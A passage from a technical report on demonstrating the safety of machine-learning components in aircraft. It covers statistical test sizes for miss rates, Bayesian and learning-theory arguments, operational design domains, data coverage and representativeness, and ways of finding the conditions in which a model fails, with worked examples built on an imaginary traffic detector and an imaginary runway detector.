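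Engineers describe this result as 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1 in 1,000. It means that a detector with a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would fail the test at least 95% of the time. The probability that this particular detector is good enough need not be 95%, because it also depends on what people knew about the detector before the test.

A single miss makes the test much longer. The tester now has to add the probability of exactly one miss:

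(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05,

which takes about 4,740 encounters. Two misses raise the number to about 6,300. The tester has to choose the number of permitted misses in advance. A team that planned for none, saw one and simply carried on to 4,740 would give a detector at the limit two chances to pass, with a total probability of about 7.6% instead of 5%. And if the team retrains the model to cure the miss, it has a new model, and the count starts again.

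The test can also reject good detectors. A detector that misses 1 conflict in 2,000, twice as good as the requirement, has only a 22% chance of getting through 2,995 encounters without a miss. One that misses 1 in 10,000 has a 74% chance. A developer who wants to pass at the first attempt therefore needs either a detector at least ten times better than the target or a longer test that permits a few misses.

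In ordinary flying, 2,995 encounters take about 300,000 hours, or three years for 100 aircraft that each fly 1,000 hours a year. Developers can speed this up by flying a second aircraft towards the first. At 20 staged encounters a day, the test takes 150 days. But encounters on the same afternoon share the same light, haze and paint on the other aircraft. If every encounter on a given day would turn out the same way, the 2,995 encounters provide only as much information as 150 independent ones. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation between failures can, in the worst case, lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

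The test encounters also have to resemble those in service and occur in the same proportions. Even then, the measured miss rate is an average across all conditions. If 1% of conflicts happen in low sun, the test contains about 30 of them, and detecting all 30 only supports a claim that the miss rate in low sun is below about 10%.

The table shows how the amount of testing needed grows with the severity of a missed alert, still assuming one conflict per 100 hours, no misses during the test and 95% confidence.

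| Class of a missed alert | Limit per flight hour | Permitted misses | Encounters | Ordinary flying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300,000 hours |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 30 million hours |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 1 in 10 million | about 30 million | 3 billion hours |

### Why flight testing cannot reach 10⁻⁹

A thousand aircraft flying day and night would need more than 340 years to accumulate 3 billion hours. Software engineers faced this problem long before neural networks, and two papers published in 1993 are still the standard statements of it.

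In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a program that may have at most a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. If it processes ten inputs a second, it handles 360,000 inputs per flight and can fail on no more than about 3 in every 10¹⁵ inputs. At that rate, it would take an average of more than a million years to see one failure with a single copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

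They then looked for ways to reduce the testing. Reliability growth models extrapolate from the rate at which a program improves as its developers remove bugs. In data from one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over the first six bugs. On that trend, the developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Running several separately written versions doesn't help either, because the calculation is valid only if the versions fail independently, and no feasible experiment can confirm this at such low failure rates. According to Littlewood and Strigini, an input that is difficult for one version is probably difficult for another, which is a reason to doubt that the failures are independent.

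Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no prior knowledge, a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a t₀ / (t₀ + t) chance of running for another t hours without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000. An even chance of a billion more hours would require a billion hours of testing without failure. The record of a development method adds little assurance. If the method has succeeded on ten projects out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, there is still a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short.

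They still considered the target reasonable. They estimated that 10⁻⁹ per hour gives about a 10% chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But others used the argument to defend the existing practice of approving software on the rigour of its development, since nobody can demonstrate 10⁻⁹. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) rejected this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. In their view, rigorous development is evidence that a program may contain no faults, but little evidence of how often a faulty one would fail. They wanted authorities to acknowledge how limited their confidence is, and to treat any decision to accept that limited confidence as a political one about risk.

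The defence of existing practice is even weaker for machine learning, because nobody can hope that a network is perfect when it has already missed aircraft in testing.

Butler and Finelli found that testing could get around this limit and reach 10⁻⁹ for a system that rarely receives an input, if engineers can test each input quickly. With one input a day and a tenth of a second per test, testing would take 1.3 years in their example. They set this case aside because flight controls process ten or more inputs a second, but conflicts between aircraft are rare. A thousand computers simulating 30-second encounters in real time would complete 30 million in about ten days.

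Any doubt then shifts to the simulation itself. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, but point out that confidence now depends on the test equipment and on the means of judging whether each output was right. For a model that uses camera images, the simulator must also generate those images. Thirty million simulated encounters in haze would give a very precise miss rate for artificial haze, but the rate in real haze may differ.

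### What earlier evidence can add

Assessors usually know something about a product before they test it. They may know how the developers worked, how similar products performed and what earlier tests found. Bayesian statistics combines this knowledge, expressed as a probability distribution called a prior, with the test results. However, an enthusiastic assessor can choose a prior that makes the product look good.

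Conservative Bayesian inference addresses the objection by requiring the assessor to commit only to the few statements that strong evidence supports (Salako and Muhammad, 2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*). Of the priors consistent with those statements, the calculation then uses the one that gives the least favourable answer.

Suppose the assessor of the traffic detector is 90% sure, before the test, that it misses no more than 1 conflict in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts that 90% at exactly 1 in 10,000. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where the detector is unacceptable but hardest to catch. After n encounters without a miss, the confidence that the detector meets its target is at least

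0.9 (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ / [0.9 (1 − 10⁻⁴)ⁿ + 0.1 (1 − 10⁻³)ⁿ].

This reaches 95% after 830 encounters instead of 2,995, and here the 95% is a degree of belief in this detector. An assessor who started out 95% sure would need no encounters, while one who started out only 50% sure would need about 3,270, which is more than with no prior.

So the method can save a lot of testing for a moderate target, but the evidence behind the initial belief then needs as much scrutiny as the test. It saves much less for extreme targets. An assessor who needs to show 10⁻⁹ per hour, and is already 90% sure of 10⁻¹⁰, would still need 830 million hours of testing without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by working back from the test to the initial belief. To claim a median of a million hours to failure after a thousand hours of testing, an observer has to believe the claim more or less from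 the start.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that when tests may be correlated, favourable results eventually reduce an assessor's confidence unless the assessor starts with enough of it. This makes sense because a long run of successes is also what one would see if the tests kept repeating the same easy case. They also found that each additional failure requires significantly more testing.

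The quality of the records also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs from driverless cars that record failures without distinguishing misses from false alarms. Assessors who tried to use such logs cautiously could still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. An operator of the traffic detector should therefore log the two separately, though this is difficult. If the pilot turns away after an alert, nobody can observe whether the aircraft would have come too close, so an analyst has to reconstruct the path the pilot would otherwise have flown. Missed alerts are even harder to identify, because they leave no trace in the detector's own log and can be found only if another sensor detected the aircraft.

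### What generalisation bounds promise

Learning theory offers another source of confidence before flight tests. Generalisation is how well performance on the data used in development carries over to new data from the same domain. A generalisation bound is a mathematical guarantee about it: except with some small probability δ, the true error rate differs from the measured one by no more than a tolerance ε. The simplest version, Hoeffding's inequality, requires

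n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

independent examples. Pai applied it to the sign detector. The safety limit was 0.124 misses per image and the requirement 0.1, so Pai took half the difference as the tolerance, ε = 0.012. With δ = 0.001 this comes to 26,393 independent images.

Pai describes the number as pessimistic, and for rare failures it is extremely so. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 1.8 million encounters to show that the traffic detector's miss rate is within 0.001 of a measured rate of zero, with δ = 0.05, whereas the direct calculation required 2,995. The inequality holds for any bounded quantity, including one that varies as much as a coin toss, so it doesn't account for how little the results vary when a detector almost never misses. The number of encounters it requires grows with 1/ε², while the number from the direct calculation grows with 1/p.

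The same formula can't determine the size of the training set as it stands, although Pai suggests it could. Training picks the weights that fit those particular examples, so the error measured on them is biased downwards. A valid bound has to hold at once for every network that training could have produced, and the simplest way to ensure this is to divide δ by the number of possible networks. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2³²'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible settings, and with Pai's tolerance the bound then requires about 77 billion training images. Mathematicians have found much sharper bounds, but this calculation shows why a guarantee based on training data alone is often too loose to use.

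Even a tight bound applies only to the average error over all inputs, and only if the inputs in service come from the same distribution as the data. Cima and colleagues, who make such bounds a central part of learning assurance, warn that the average can hide weak performance in some regions of the operating space and recommend examining the average error in separate subsets. This is sensible, but each subset then needs enough data of its own.

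### Being at least as good as the pilot

If an absolute target is too expensive to demonstrate, a team might prefer a relative one. JSP 936 lets British defence teams argue that a new arrangement is "globally at least equivalent" to the one it replaces. A relative target is attractive where people make many mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini gave the example of robotic surgery, where even a moderately dependable robot could often reduce the risk.

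Suppose that pilots without the detector miss 1 conflict in 50. To show with 95% confidence that the detector does at least as well, a tester needs only 149 encounters without a miss. The test needs so few encounters because this target is less strict than the limit for a major failure. At one conflict per 100 hours, a miss rate of 1 in 50 means 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed alerts per hour, which is 20 times that limit.

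The pilots' miss rate also has to be estimated. If researchers watched 200 encounters and pilots missed 4, the 95% confidence interval for their true rate would run from about 0.5% to 5%. A detector that misses 2% might therefore miss four times as often as the pilots, or less than half as often. A cautious team would set the target at the lower end of the interval, which would raise the number of test encounters needed from 149 to about 600.

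A more serious problem is that the detector works alongside the pilot and may change how the pilot behaves. Safety depends on how often both miss the same aircraft. Suppose that pilots alone miss 2% of conflicts. They are then given a detector that misses 10%, come to rely on it, look outside less and now miss 20%. If the two sets of misses are independent, both miss 2% of conflicts, so the detector has brought no improvement. If both tend to miss the same aircraft, such as pale ones against cloud, the combined miss rate is higher than before. The ratings by Cima and colleagues explicitly assume that the crew stay as alert as before. Showing equivalence requires testing that assumption with real crews who have used the system long enough to trust it.

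The claim should also compare the two arrangements in each important condition, because a lower total can hide a new danger in some of them. With those safeguards, it is a good minimum for deciding whether a system is worth fielding, but it doesn't replace the limit from the hazard analysis.

### Weighting misses against false alarms

All these targets concern misses, but a detector that raised an alert every second would never miss anything. The safety score in the US Army's armaments research is meant to combine misses and false alerts in one number. Werner, Schumeg and colleagues describe it in *Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models* as accuracy with a weight on each of the four possible outcomes: correct alerts, correct silences, false alerts and misses. An expert estimates the cost of each outcome, and each weight is that outcome's cost divided by the sum of the four costs.

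Weighting misses and false alerts differently can reverse a ranking based on accuracy. Suppose two traffic detectors each process 10,000 video clips, of which 100 contain a conflict. Detector A misses 10 conflicts and raises no false alerts, so it is 99.9% accurate. Detector B misses 1 conflict and raises 99 false alerts, so it is 99% accurate. If a miss is given 100 times the weight of a false alert, A's errors total 1,000 and B's total 199, so B ranks higher.

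Werner and colleagues want to take the costs from existing standards, to avoid relying on expert opinion alone. For safety, they suggest the hazard categories in MIL-STD-882E, the US military's system safety standard, and for reliability, the definitions testers already use to score failures. This would help teams agree on which errors are worse. Someone still has to decide how many false alerts are as bad as one miss. If that number were 5 instead of 100, A would win again.

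The score also depends on how many conflicts the test contains. If each clip lasts 30 seconds, 100 hours of ordinary flying contain 12,000 clips and only one conflict. B would raise about 120 false alerts, more than one an hour, and its expected cost would be about 121 units. A would raise none and have an expected cost of 10. The ranking reverses again, even though the detectors and weights are the same, because conflicts are much rarer in service than in the test.

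Neither detector is acceptable, because the hazard analysis allows 1 missed conflict in 1,000, while A missed 1 in 10 and B missed 1 in 100. A weighted total would not show this. A specification should set separate limits on misses per conflict and false alerts per hour, and use the score only to choose between detectors that meet both.

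## Defining the operating domain and checking that the data cover it

Developers have to write the operational design domain (ODD) before they collect data, because it specifies the conditions to which a measured miss rate applies and determines what the training data must contain.

### Writing an ODD

EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024), which is provisional guidance and not a rule, defines operating conditions at two levels. EASA has since proposed a new issue. In the 2024 paper, the operational domain (OD) is the set of conditions in which the whole system has to work, and the operational design domain (ODD) is the corresponding set for the part that contains the model. The ODD repeats the OD in finer detail and adds parameters that matter only to the model, such as camera image contrast or blur from vibration.

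The table applies this to the imaginary runway model, with invented figures.

| Parameter | System's OD | Model's ODD | Link or exclusion | Data requirement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sun height | Any | At least 10° | The display shows no outline below 10° | At least 5% of approaches with the sun at 10–15° |
| Distance to touchdown | 3 km to 500 m | 4 km to 300 m | None | Pictures along the whole approach |
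| Aircraft height | 160 m to 25 m | 250 m to 12 m | Within 20% of a 3° glide path at that distance | Approaches above and below the ideal path |
| Runway surface | Dry, wet or snowy | Dry or wet | Snow excluded | Wet runways at several airports |
| Image blur | Not specified | Up to 3 pixels | Increases with vibration | Recordings from flight, not from a parked aircraft |

To write such a table, engineers list every parameter that could change the picture or the right answer, then set a range for each. EASA lets the model's range be narrower than the system's, as with sun height, if the model performs well enough only in part of the OD. The system then needs another way to handle the rest. In exceptional cases, the model's range can be wider, as with distance, to improve its performance. This helps because models tend to do worst at the edges of their training data, and the wider range moves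 those edges away from the conditions of use.

The next step is to define how the parameters are linked. An aircraft on a 3° glide path is about 157 metres up when it is 3 km from touchdown. A height of 20 metres is within the range for height, but an aircraft that low at 3 km is not on a normal approach. Without the link, the developers would collect pictures of approaches that nobody should fly. Exclusions such as snow also need to be explicit, so that nobody mistakes them for oversights.

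EASA wants subject experts to review the operating domain's parameters, their ranges and the links between them, including conditions described in words, such as weather. But *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI-Based Applications Compatible to Future EASA Regulations* (2025) points out that EASA gives developers no guidance on format or method.

### Deriving an ODD from recorded data

Experts cannot always specify the links, especially those that involve the weather. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, worked backwards from recorded data. They placed a bell-shaped curve, called a kernel, on each recorded state. The kernel on record i gives any new state x a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1, which falls as x moves away from the record. They combined the scores as

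α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × … × (1 − α_N(x)),

and counted x as inside the ODD if α(x) reached a threshold. Kernels are wide where records are close together and narrow around isolated records, so one odd record adds little to the domain. If engineers know that certain states are outside the ODD, the algorithm shrinks the kernels that contribute most until those states drop out. The threshold comes from records held back for the purpose, and here it was set to exclude about 10% of new states like those in the records.

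The test cases were two experimental collision-avoidance systems based on neural networks. The vertical system advises pilots to climb or descend, and the horizontal system advises turns. The researchers already knew each system's ODD, so they could check the method's results. More than 99% of the states the method accepted were inside the ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the test states inside the vertical system's ODD and 46% of those inside the horizontal system's, because the recorded data missed large parts of both domains. Half of the test states were slightly altered copies of recorded ones, so the share accepted across each whole domain was probably lower.

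Kernels did much better than a convex boundary drawn around all the records. In one experiment, the researchers removed a region from the vertical system's data. The convex boundary wrongly accepted 55% of points from that region, compared with 4% for the kernels, which fell to about 0.5% once the algorithm had examples of points to exclude.

Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the method identifies where data are dense, which does not establish that operation there is safe. It keeps dangerous conditions in the ODD if they appear in the records and excludes harmless ones that nobody recorded. The method is therefore more useful for checking an ODD written by experts. Conditions that the experts listed but the records lack show what data to collect, and recorded conditions outside the experts' ODD may reveal a range or link that the experts got wrong.

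### Why nobody can test every combination

Ten parameters, each divided into five bands, give 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combinations. At 20 test flights a day, trying each combination once would take more than 1,300 years.

EASA's guidance sets a more modest target, an evaluation of performance that covers all pairs of ODD parameters. Ten parameters with five bands each form 45 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of bands, so there are 1,125 combinations to cover. Each test covers 45 of them, one for each pair of parameters. Covering them all therefore takes at least 25 tests, and a few dozen well-chosen tests are enough.

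Pairwise coverage can miss any failure that needs three conditions together. Suppose the runway model fails only when the sun is low, the runway is wet and the aircraft is flying towards the sun. Three tests could cover every pair of these conditions without triggering the failure: a low sun behind the aircraft with a wet runway, a low sun ahead with a dry runway, and a high sun ahead with a wet runway. If a team covers every pair with 40 tests, those tests can include at most 40 of the 125 combinations of values for any three parameters, so at least two-thirds of those combinations go untested.

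One successful test of each pair is also weak evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% for every pair of values takes 29 tests of each pair without a failure, or at least 725 tests in total. For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the minimum is about 75,000 tests.

The count also depends on the width of the bands, which EASA leaves to the applicant. Ten bands per parameter would give 4,500 pairs of values instead of 1,125. Wider bands make full coverage easier to achieve, so anyone judging a claim of full coverage should ask why the applicant chose those widths.

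### A 2026 attempt at full coverage

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard than covering pairs. It requires at least one test in every combination of bands, except those that are impossible or irrelevant to safety. The paper applies this standard to VerticalCAS, a version of the vertical collision-avoidance system described above.

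VerticalCAS has five inputs. Stefani and colleagues divided the relative altitude of the two aircraft into 100 bands, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32 and the time to closest approach into 60. The system's previous advice has nine possible values. This makes 55,296,000 combinations, which they reduced in three steps:

- They merged the nine values of the previous advice into one, and did the same with the other aircraft's vertical speed, because it flew level in all their scenarios. That left 192,000 combinations.
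- They removed aircraft too far apart in altitude to collide in the time left. A collision risk means coming within 100 feet vertically, and the aircraft with the system can climb or descend at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With 10 seconds left, any separation above about 633 feet is therefore safe.
- They removed encounters in which the aircraft were already moving apart vertically.

The last two steps left 76,416 combinations. The researchers looked for these in 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations and found 2,001 of them, or 2.62%. This shows that a dataset can have many rows and still miss most combinations, but it doesn't discredit the simulations, which nobody had designed for coverage. The method also lists every missing combination, and developers can use the list to create new simulations.

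The reduction probably does not keep every combination relevant to safety, although Stefani and colleagues say it does. The altitude limit rests on simple physics, but it holds only if the other aircraft flies level. If that aircraft could also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the limit after 10 seconds would rise to about 1,170 feet. Merging the other aircraft's vertical speeds into one band therefore narrows the ODD, and a real system would have to undo that step.

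Excluding cases where the aircraft are moving apart vertically is harder to defend, because the network could still give bad advice in them. Suppose an aircraft is 300 feet below another and descending, with 20 seconds to closest approach. If the network wrongly tells the pilot to climb, the aircraft would close the gap in 12 seconds at 1,500 feet per minute. The reduced standard does not require testing this case.

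The case study also varied only three parameters, so it doesn't show that the method works with many. The method counts a combination as covered if it has at least one data point, even if the network's advice there was wrong. Stefani and colleagues therefore describe coverage as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

### Checking the proportions

EASA distinguishes completeness, which means that the data cover every part of the operational design domain (ODD), from representativeness, which means that the data follow the distribution expected in service. Data can be complete but not representative if they cover the whole ODD in the wrong proportions.

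For simple parameters, EASA suggests standard statistical tests such as the chi-squared test. For each band, the test squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides the result by the expected count. The sum over all bands is χ². The test rejects almost all large datasets. Suppose half of all approaches should be in the morning and the data contain 50.2%. With 1,000 approaches, χ² is 0.016 and the data pass. With a million, χ² is 16 and they fail, although the difference is just as unimportant.

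Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems*, had this problem with the same kind of simulation data. They replaced the test with two measures of the size of the mismatch. Cramér's V is √(χ²/n), where n is the number of data points, so it doesn't grow with the dataset. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is D = Σ P ln(P/Q), summed over the bands, where P is the expected share in a band and Q is the observed share. It is zero for a perfect match and rises steeply where the data lack something the target distribution contains. Stefani and colleagues treat a D of 0.5 or more as a failure, though this limit is their own, not EASA's.

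Relative altitude had data in about 90% of its bands, but its D was 1.04. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of the other aircraft's altitude, while the target distribution was much wider. That target was an assumption, and the researchers accept that real encounters may be concentrated at small altitude differences. The failure may therefore be partly due to the choice of target. A developer should base the target on real flight records where these exist, and document the source.

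The published values of V should be used with caution, because those for parameters with 100 bands seem to be about ten times too small. For small mismatches, D is close to V²/2, so the D of 0.0236 for the distance between the aircraft implies a V of about 0.22, but the published value is 0.021. Stefani and colleagues seem to have divided by an extra √99 that is not in their formula. Without that division, the V for relative altitude rises from 0.17, which they rate as good, to about 1.7, far above their failure limit of 0.4.

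Balance can conflict with representativeness. A balanced dataset contains enough of each important condition, even the rare ones. Suppose the runway model fails on 1 in 1,000 dry approaches and 1 in 100 wet ones, and 10% of landings are on wet runways. A representative test would give a failure rate of about 0.19%. A test with equal numbers of wet and dry approaches would give 0.55%, but would measure the wet failure rate much more precisely. The solution is to test each condition separately, with enough data for each, and then weight the results by how often the condition occurs in service.

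### Relevance, accuracy and the limits of tools

Data are relevant if they suit the intended use. Pictures taken with a different camera, or before an airport repainted its runways, may not be relevant. EASA also expects developers to trace each item back to its source and to show that nothing corrupted it on the way.

Accuracy includes the accuracy of the labels, which record the right answers used in training and testing. If 1 label in 200 is wrong, a perfect model will seem to fail on 1 picture in 200, and a test against those labels can't show a failure rate as low as 1 in 1,000. Testers can recheck every apparent failure, but that doesn't find cases where the model and the person who labelled the picture made the same mistake. An independent team should therefore relabel a random sample as well. EASA also warns that cleaning the data can introduce errors, for example when someone deletes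 rare but real conditions as "outliers".

EASA commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, partly to find out which tools could check whether data are complete and representative. An Airbus subsidiary, a French testing laboratory and a software company carried it out. In *MLEAP*, Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues (2024) reviewed more than 80 references and identified over 15 factors that influence these two properties, from the design of the ODD to how developers process the data. They then tried the most promising methods on three aviation tasks: transcribing air traffic control speech, finding damage in pictures of aircraft, and avoiding collisions between drones and other aircraft.

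Several methods gave useful information about tables of numbers and images, but the results for speech were unhelpful. No tool could isolate the effect of even a few of the factors, and experts had to interpret the results of every tool carefully. Two attempts to compensate for unbalanced data in the collision-avoidance task did not clearly improve generalisation.

Galibert and colleagues concluded that the assessment must use both the ODD and the trained model. Developers can use the ODD to decide what data to collect, then examine the model's errors to find what the data lacked. Using both is particularly important for images because, as EASA concedes, nobody can list every possible background in a picture. A complete table of parameters therefore does not guarantee a complete set of pictures.

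### Keeping the datasets separate

Like JSP 936, EASA requires three separate datasets, which it calls the training, validation and test sets. Developers use the validation set to compare versions of the model, so despite its name it cannot serve as independent evidence.

For safety-related uses, EASA specifies that the test set should share no data points with the training and validation sets. This is too weak for camera models, because consecutive pictures are almost identical. A one-minute approach at ten pictures a second produces 600 of them. If a developer assigns pictures to the sets at random, nearly every test picture will closely match one in the training set, and the test will overstate how well the model performs. Each approach should therefore go entirely into one set. If the model has to work at new airports, some airports should appear only in the test set.

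If the model fails a test and the developers use the results to improve it, they have partly fitted the model to that test set. EASA warns that they may then need a new one, so a sensible plan reserves data for several rounds of testing.

### When synthetic data are acceptable

Developers can fill gaps in the data by altering real pictures or generating artificial ones. Altering pictures takes little effort but can create impossible inputs. For example, flipping a picture of a runway reverses the number painted on it.

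EASA prefers test data from real operation, with synthetic data added where appropriate, for example at or beyond the limits of the aircraft's flight envelope. Its one exception is for surrogate models, which imitate an existing calculation. The network in MLEAP's drone task is a surrogate model because it has to reproduce a set of lookup tables. The tables define the correct outputs, so test data generated from them are as good as any other. The network can still reproduce mistakes in the tables, so the tables need a separate check.

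For a model that uses camera images, the developer has to show that results on synthetic images predict results on real ones. One way is to recreate several hundred real approaches in the simulator and compare the model's errors on each pair. The model should fail at similar rates and in similar circumstances in both. This supports using the simulator only for conditions like those compared. A match in haze is weak evidence of a match in glare, which the simulator produces by different calculations. The test report should also give real and synthetic results separately, since many successes on easy synthetic images could otherwise hide a few failures on real ones.

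### How an ODD goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to leave out a parameter that matters, because every coverage measure takes the list of parameters as given. Suppose an airport replaces its runway lights with LEDs that flicker too fast for people to see, so a camera records them as off in some frames. If the ODD doesn't mention the type of lighting, the data can cover 100% of the ODD without including any runway with LED lights. The developer can look for missing parameters by grouping the model's errors to see what they have in common, and by searching for new ways to make the model fail.

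Ignoring correlations between parameters can also hide gaps in the data. Suppose 10% of approaches in service have a low sun and 10% have a wet runway, and the data match both figures, but the developers filmed all the wet runways around midday during one rainy week. The data pass the check on each parameter but contain no approaches with a low sun over a wet runway, when reflections are worst. A pairwise check would find this gap. The proportions used by Stefani and colleagues would miss it because they treat one parameter at a time.

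An ODD that suits one use may also not suit another. Before anyone reuses a model, EASA asks for an assessment of whether the old and new ODDs are compatible. Moving an approved function to another airport counts as a change of installation, where EASA expects the parameter ranges to shift but no new parameters to appear. Using the model for a different function, such as detecting drones instead of aircraft, is a change of application and requires repeating nearly all the work.

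A team that installs a civil runway model in a military transport aircraft should treat the move as a change of application, rather than just a change of installation, and begin with a new list of parameters. The model still does the same job, but military flying involves smoke, unmarked dirt strips and much steeper approaches, some of which need parameters that the civil ODD lacks. For British forces, JSP 936 already requires teams to identify such differences.

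Representative data are also less informative when an enemy can make rare conditions common. In civil flying, a rare condition contributes little to the average failure rate. But an enemy who discovers that smoke of a certain colour hides the runway can use it wherever the aircraft tries to land. For military use, the failure rate in each condition an enemy could create therefore matters more than the average, and each of those conditions needs enough data for a separate estimate.

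## Finding the conditions in which a model fails

Even when test data cover the ODD in the right proportions, an average miss rate can hide a model's brittleness. Testers therefore look for failures in steps, starting by sorting the results they already have and ending by searching for inputs that make the model fail.

### Results by condition

Suppose the traffic detector misses 0.05% of conflicts in ordinary light and 20% in low-sun glare, which affects 1% of encounters.

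| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate | Misses per 100,000 encounters | Share of all misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary light | 99% | 0.05% | about 50 | 20% |
| Low-sun glare | 1% | 20% | 200 | 80% |
| All encounters | 100% | about 0.25% | about 250 | 100% |

The limit from the hazard analysis was 0.1%, so the detector misses two and a half times as many conflicts as the limit allows, and 80% of the misses come from the 1% of encounters that occur in glare. Even if the detector never missed a conflict in ordinary light, the total miss rate would still be 0.2%. Cutting the miss rate in glare from 20% to 5% would bring the total down to the limit.

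An equally brittle detector can also have an acceptable average miss rate. If glare affected only 0.2% of encounters, the overall miss rate would be 0.09%, just inside the limit, but the detector would still miss one in five conflicts in glare.

Failures this frequent are easy to find by testing in the conditions where they occur. At a miss rate of 20%, 14 independent encounters in glare have about a 95% chance of including at least one miss. Fourteen encounters from ordinary flying would probably include no glare.

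The full report of the MLEAP project, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), describes a network for detecting dents in pictures of aircraft skin. Its average precision, a score that accounts for both missed dents and false reports, was 62%, against a target of 95%. The score was 69% for dents lit by an LED lamp, whose beam changes shape across a dent, and 55% for dents in ambient light. Galibert and colleagues add that even at 95%, developers need to know how the remaining 5% of errors are spread.

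Testers can sort results only by conditions that someone recorded. If the log leaves out the sun's direction, the misses in glare are mixed in with the results for clear weather. Sorting into many categories also produces false leads. If testers compare 100 categories and flag any result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, they will flag about five even if the model performs equally well in all of them. Testers should check a suspicious category with new encounters before acting on it.

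### Graded disturbances and sensor faults

Recordings seldom include every kind of bad weather, so testers add disturbances to good recordings. They might replay 500 encounters that the traffic detector handled correctly, first with 1 pixel of blur, then with 2, 3 and 4. Nothing else changes between runs, so any new miss comes from the blur. If the misses were 0, 1, 2 and 90, performance would collapse between 3 and 4 pixels. That would leave little margin if the ODD permits blur of up to 3 pixels, and the testers would next try smaller steps between 3 and 4.

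*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a larger set of this kind, built to evaluate monitors for a runway detector. The researchers started with 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways absent from the training data. They applied brightness changes, defocus blur, frosted blur, fog and noise, each at three severities, which gave 33,180 altered pictures. The aircraft's recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so checking those values against the ODD could not detect the changes.

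Sensor faults need similar tests, with frozen frames, dead pixels, oil on the lens or a stuck exposure setting. Each fault should last for a realistic time, since the system may discard a single bad frame.

Artificial disturbances help find a model's failures only to the extent that they resemble real ones. A simple brightness filter lightens the whole image equally, whereas a low sun saturates part of the sensor, scatters light inside the lens and can make the camera shorten its exposure, which darkens the rest of the image. A detector could therefore pass the brightness test at every severity and still miss one in five aircraft near the sun.

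The steps that follow the network can also magnify a small disturbance. *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) describes a landing system in which a network proposes possible runways, each with a confidence score. Software keeps the one with the highest score, and a geometric calculation turns points on that runway into the aircraft's position. If two parallel runways scored 0.81 and 0.80, a slight tilt of the image could reverse their ranking and shift the estimated position by the distance between the runways. Testers therefore need to measure the error in the final position estimate as well as in the network's output.

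### Real data from new places and seasons

Testing how a model performs in unfamiliar surroundings requires real pictures from places and seasons that the developers did not use. In *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection*, Chigot, Wilson and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse a runway detector performed at night than by day. They trained Faster R-CNN, a standard object detector, on 1,000 real pictures from 19 airports and tested it on 200 daytime and 200 night-time pictures from eight other airports. Average precision fell from 58.6 by day to 15.2 at night, on a scale of 0 to 100. This version of the score also penalises boxes that fit the runway loosely, so it is not the percentage of runways found.

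The researchers then added 10,000 pictures from the X-Plane flight simulator, half of them at night. These pictures included 180 airports that were missing from the real training data. The night score rose to 43.4 and the day score to 66.8, leaving a gap of 23 points. The synthetic night pictures probably account for much of the gain at night, but the published comparison does not isolate their effect, because it gives no night score for a detector trained with only daytime simulator pictures.

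Eight airports are a small sample of places, however many pictures come from each. If a model failed at one airport in five, a test at eight airports chosen at random would have a 17% chance of including none of the airports where it fails. The same problem arose in MLEAP's speech task, where a model trained on recordings from French airports performed less well on a wider range of accents.

Testing on images from a different simulator is cheaper but gives weaker evidence. In *LARD 2.0*, Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026) rendered the same landing approaches with two flight simulators and three virtual globes, which are 3D maps made from satellite images. A detector trained only on X-Plane images did well on new X-Plane images but poorly on images from the other four sources. Training on all five gave the best average performance.

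All of those test pictures were synthetic, so the result mainly concerns dependence on one program's rendering style. Results on real pictures may differ. In the daytime test by Chigot and colleagues, a detector trained only on X-Plane pictures scored 59.0, about the same as the one trained on real pictures. They suggest that the X-Plane detector benefited from earlier training on ordinary photographs.

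### Edge cases and the boundary of the ODD

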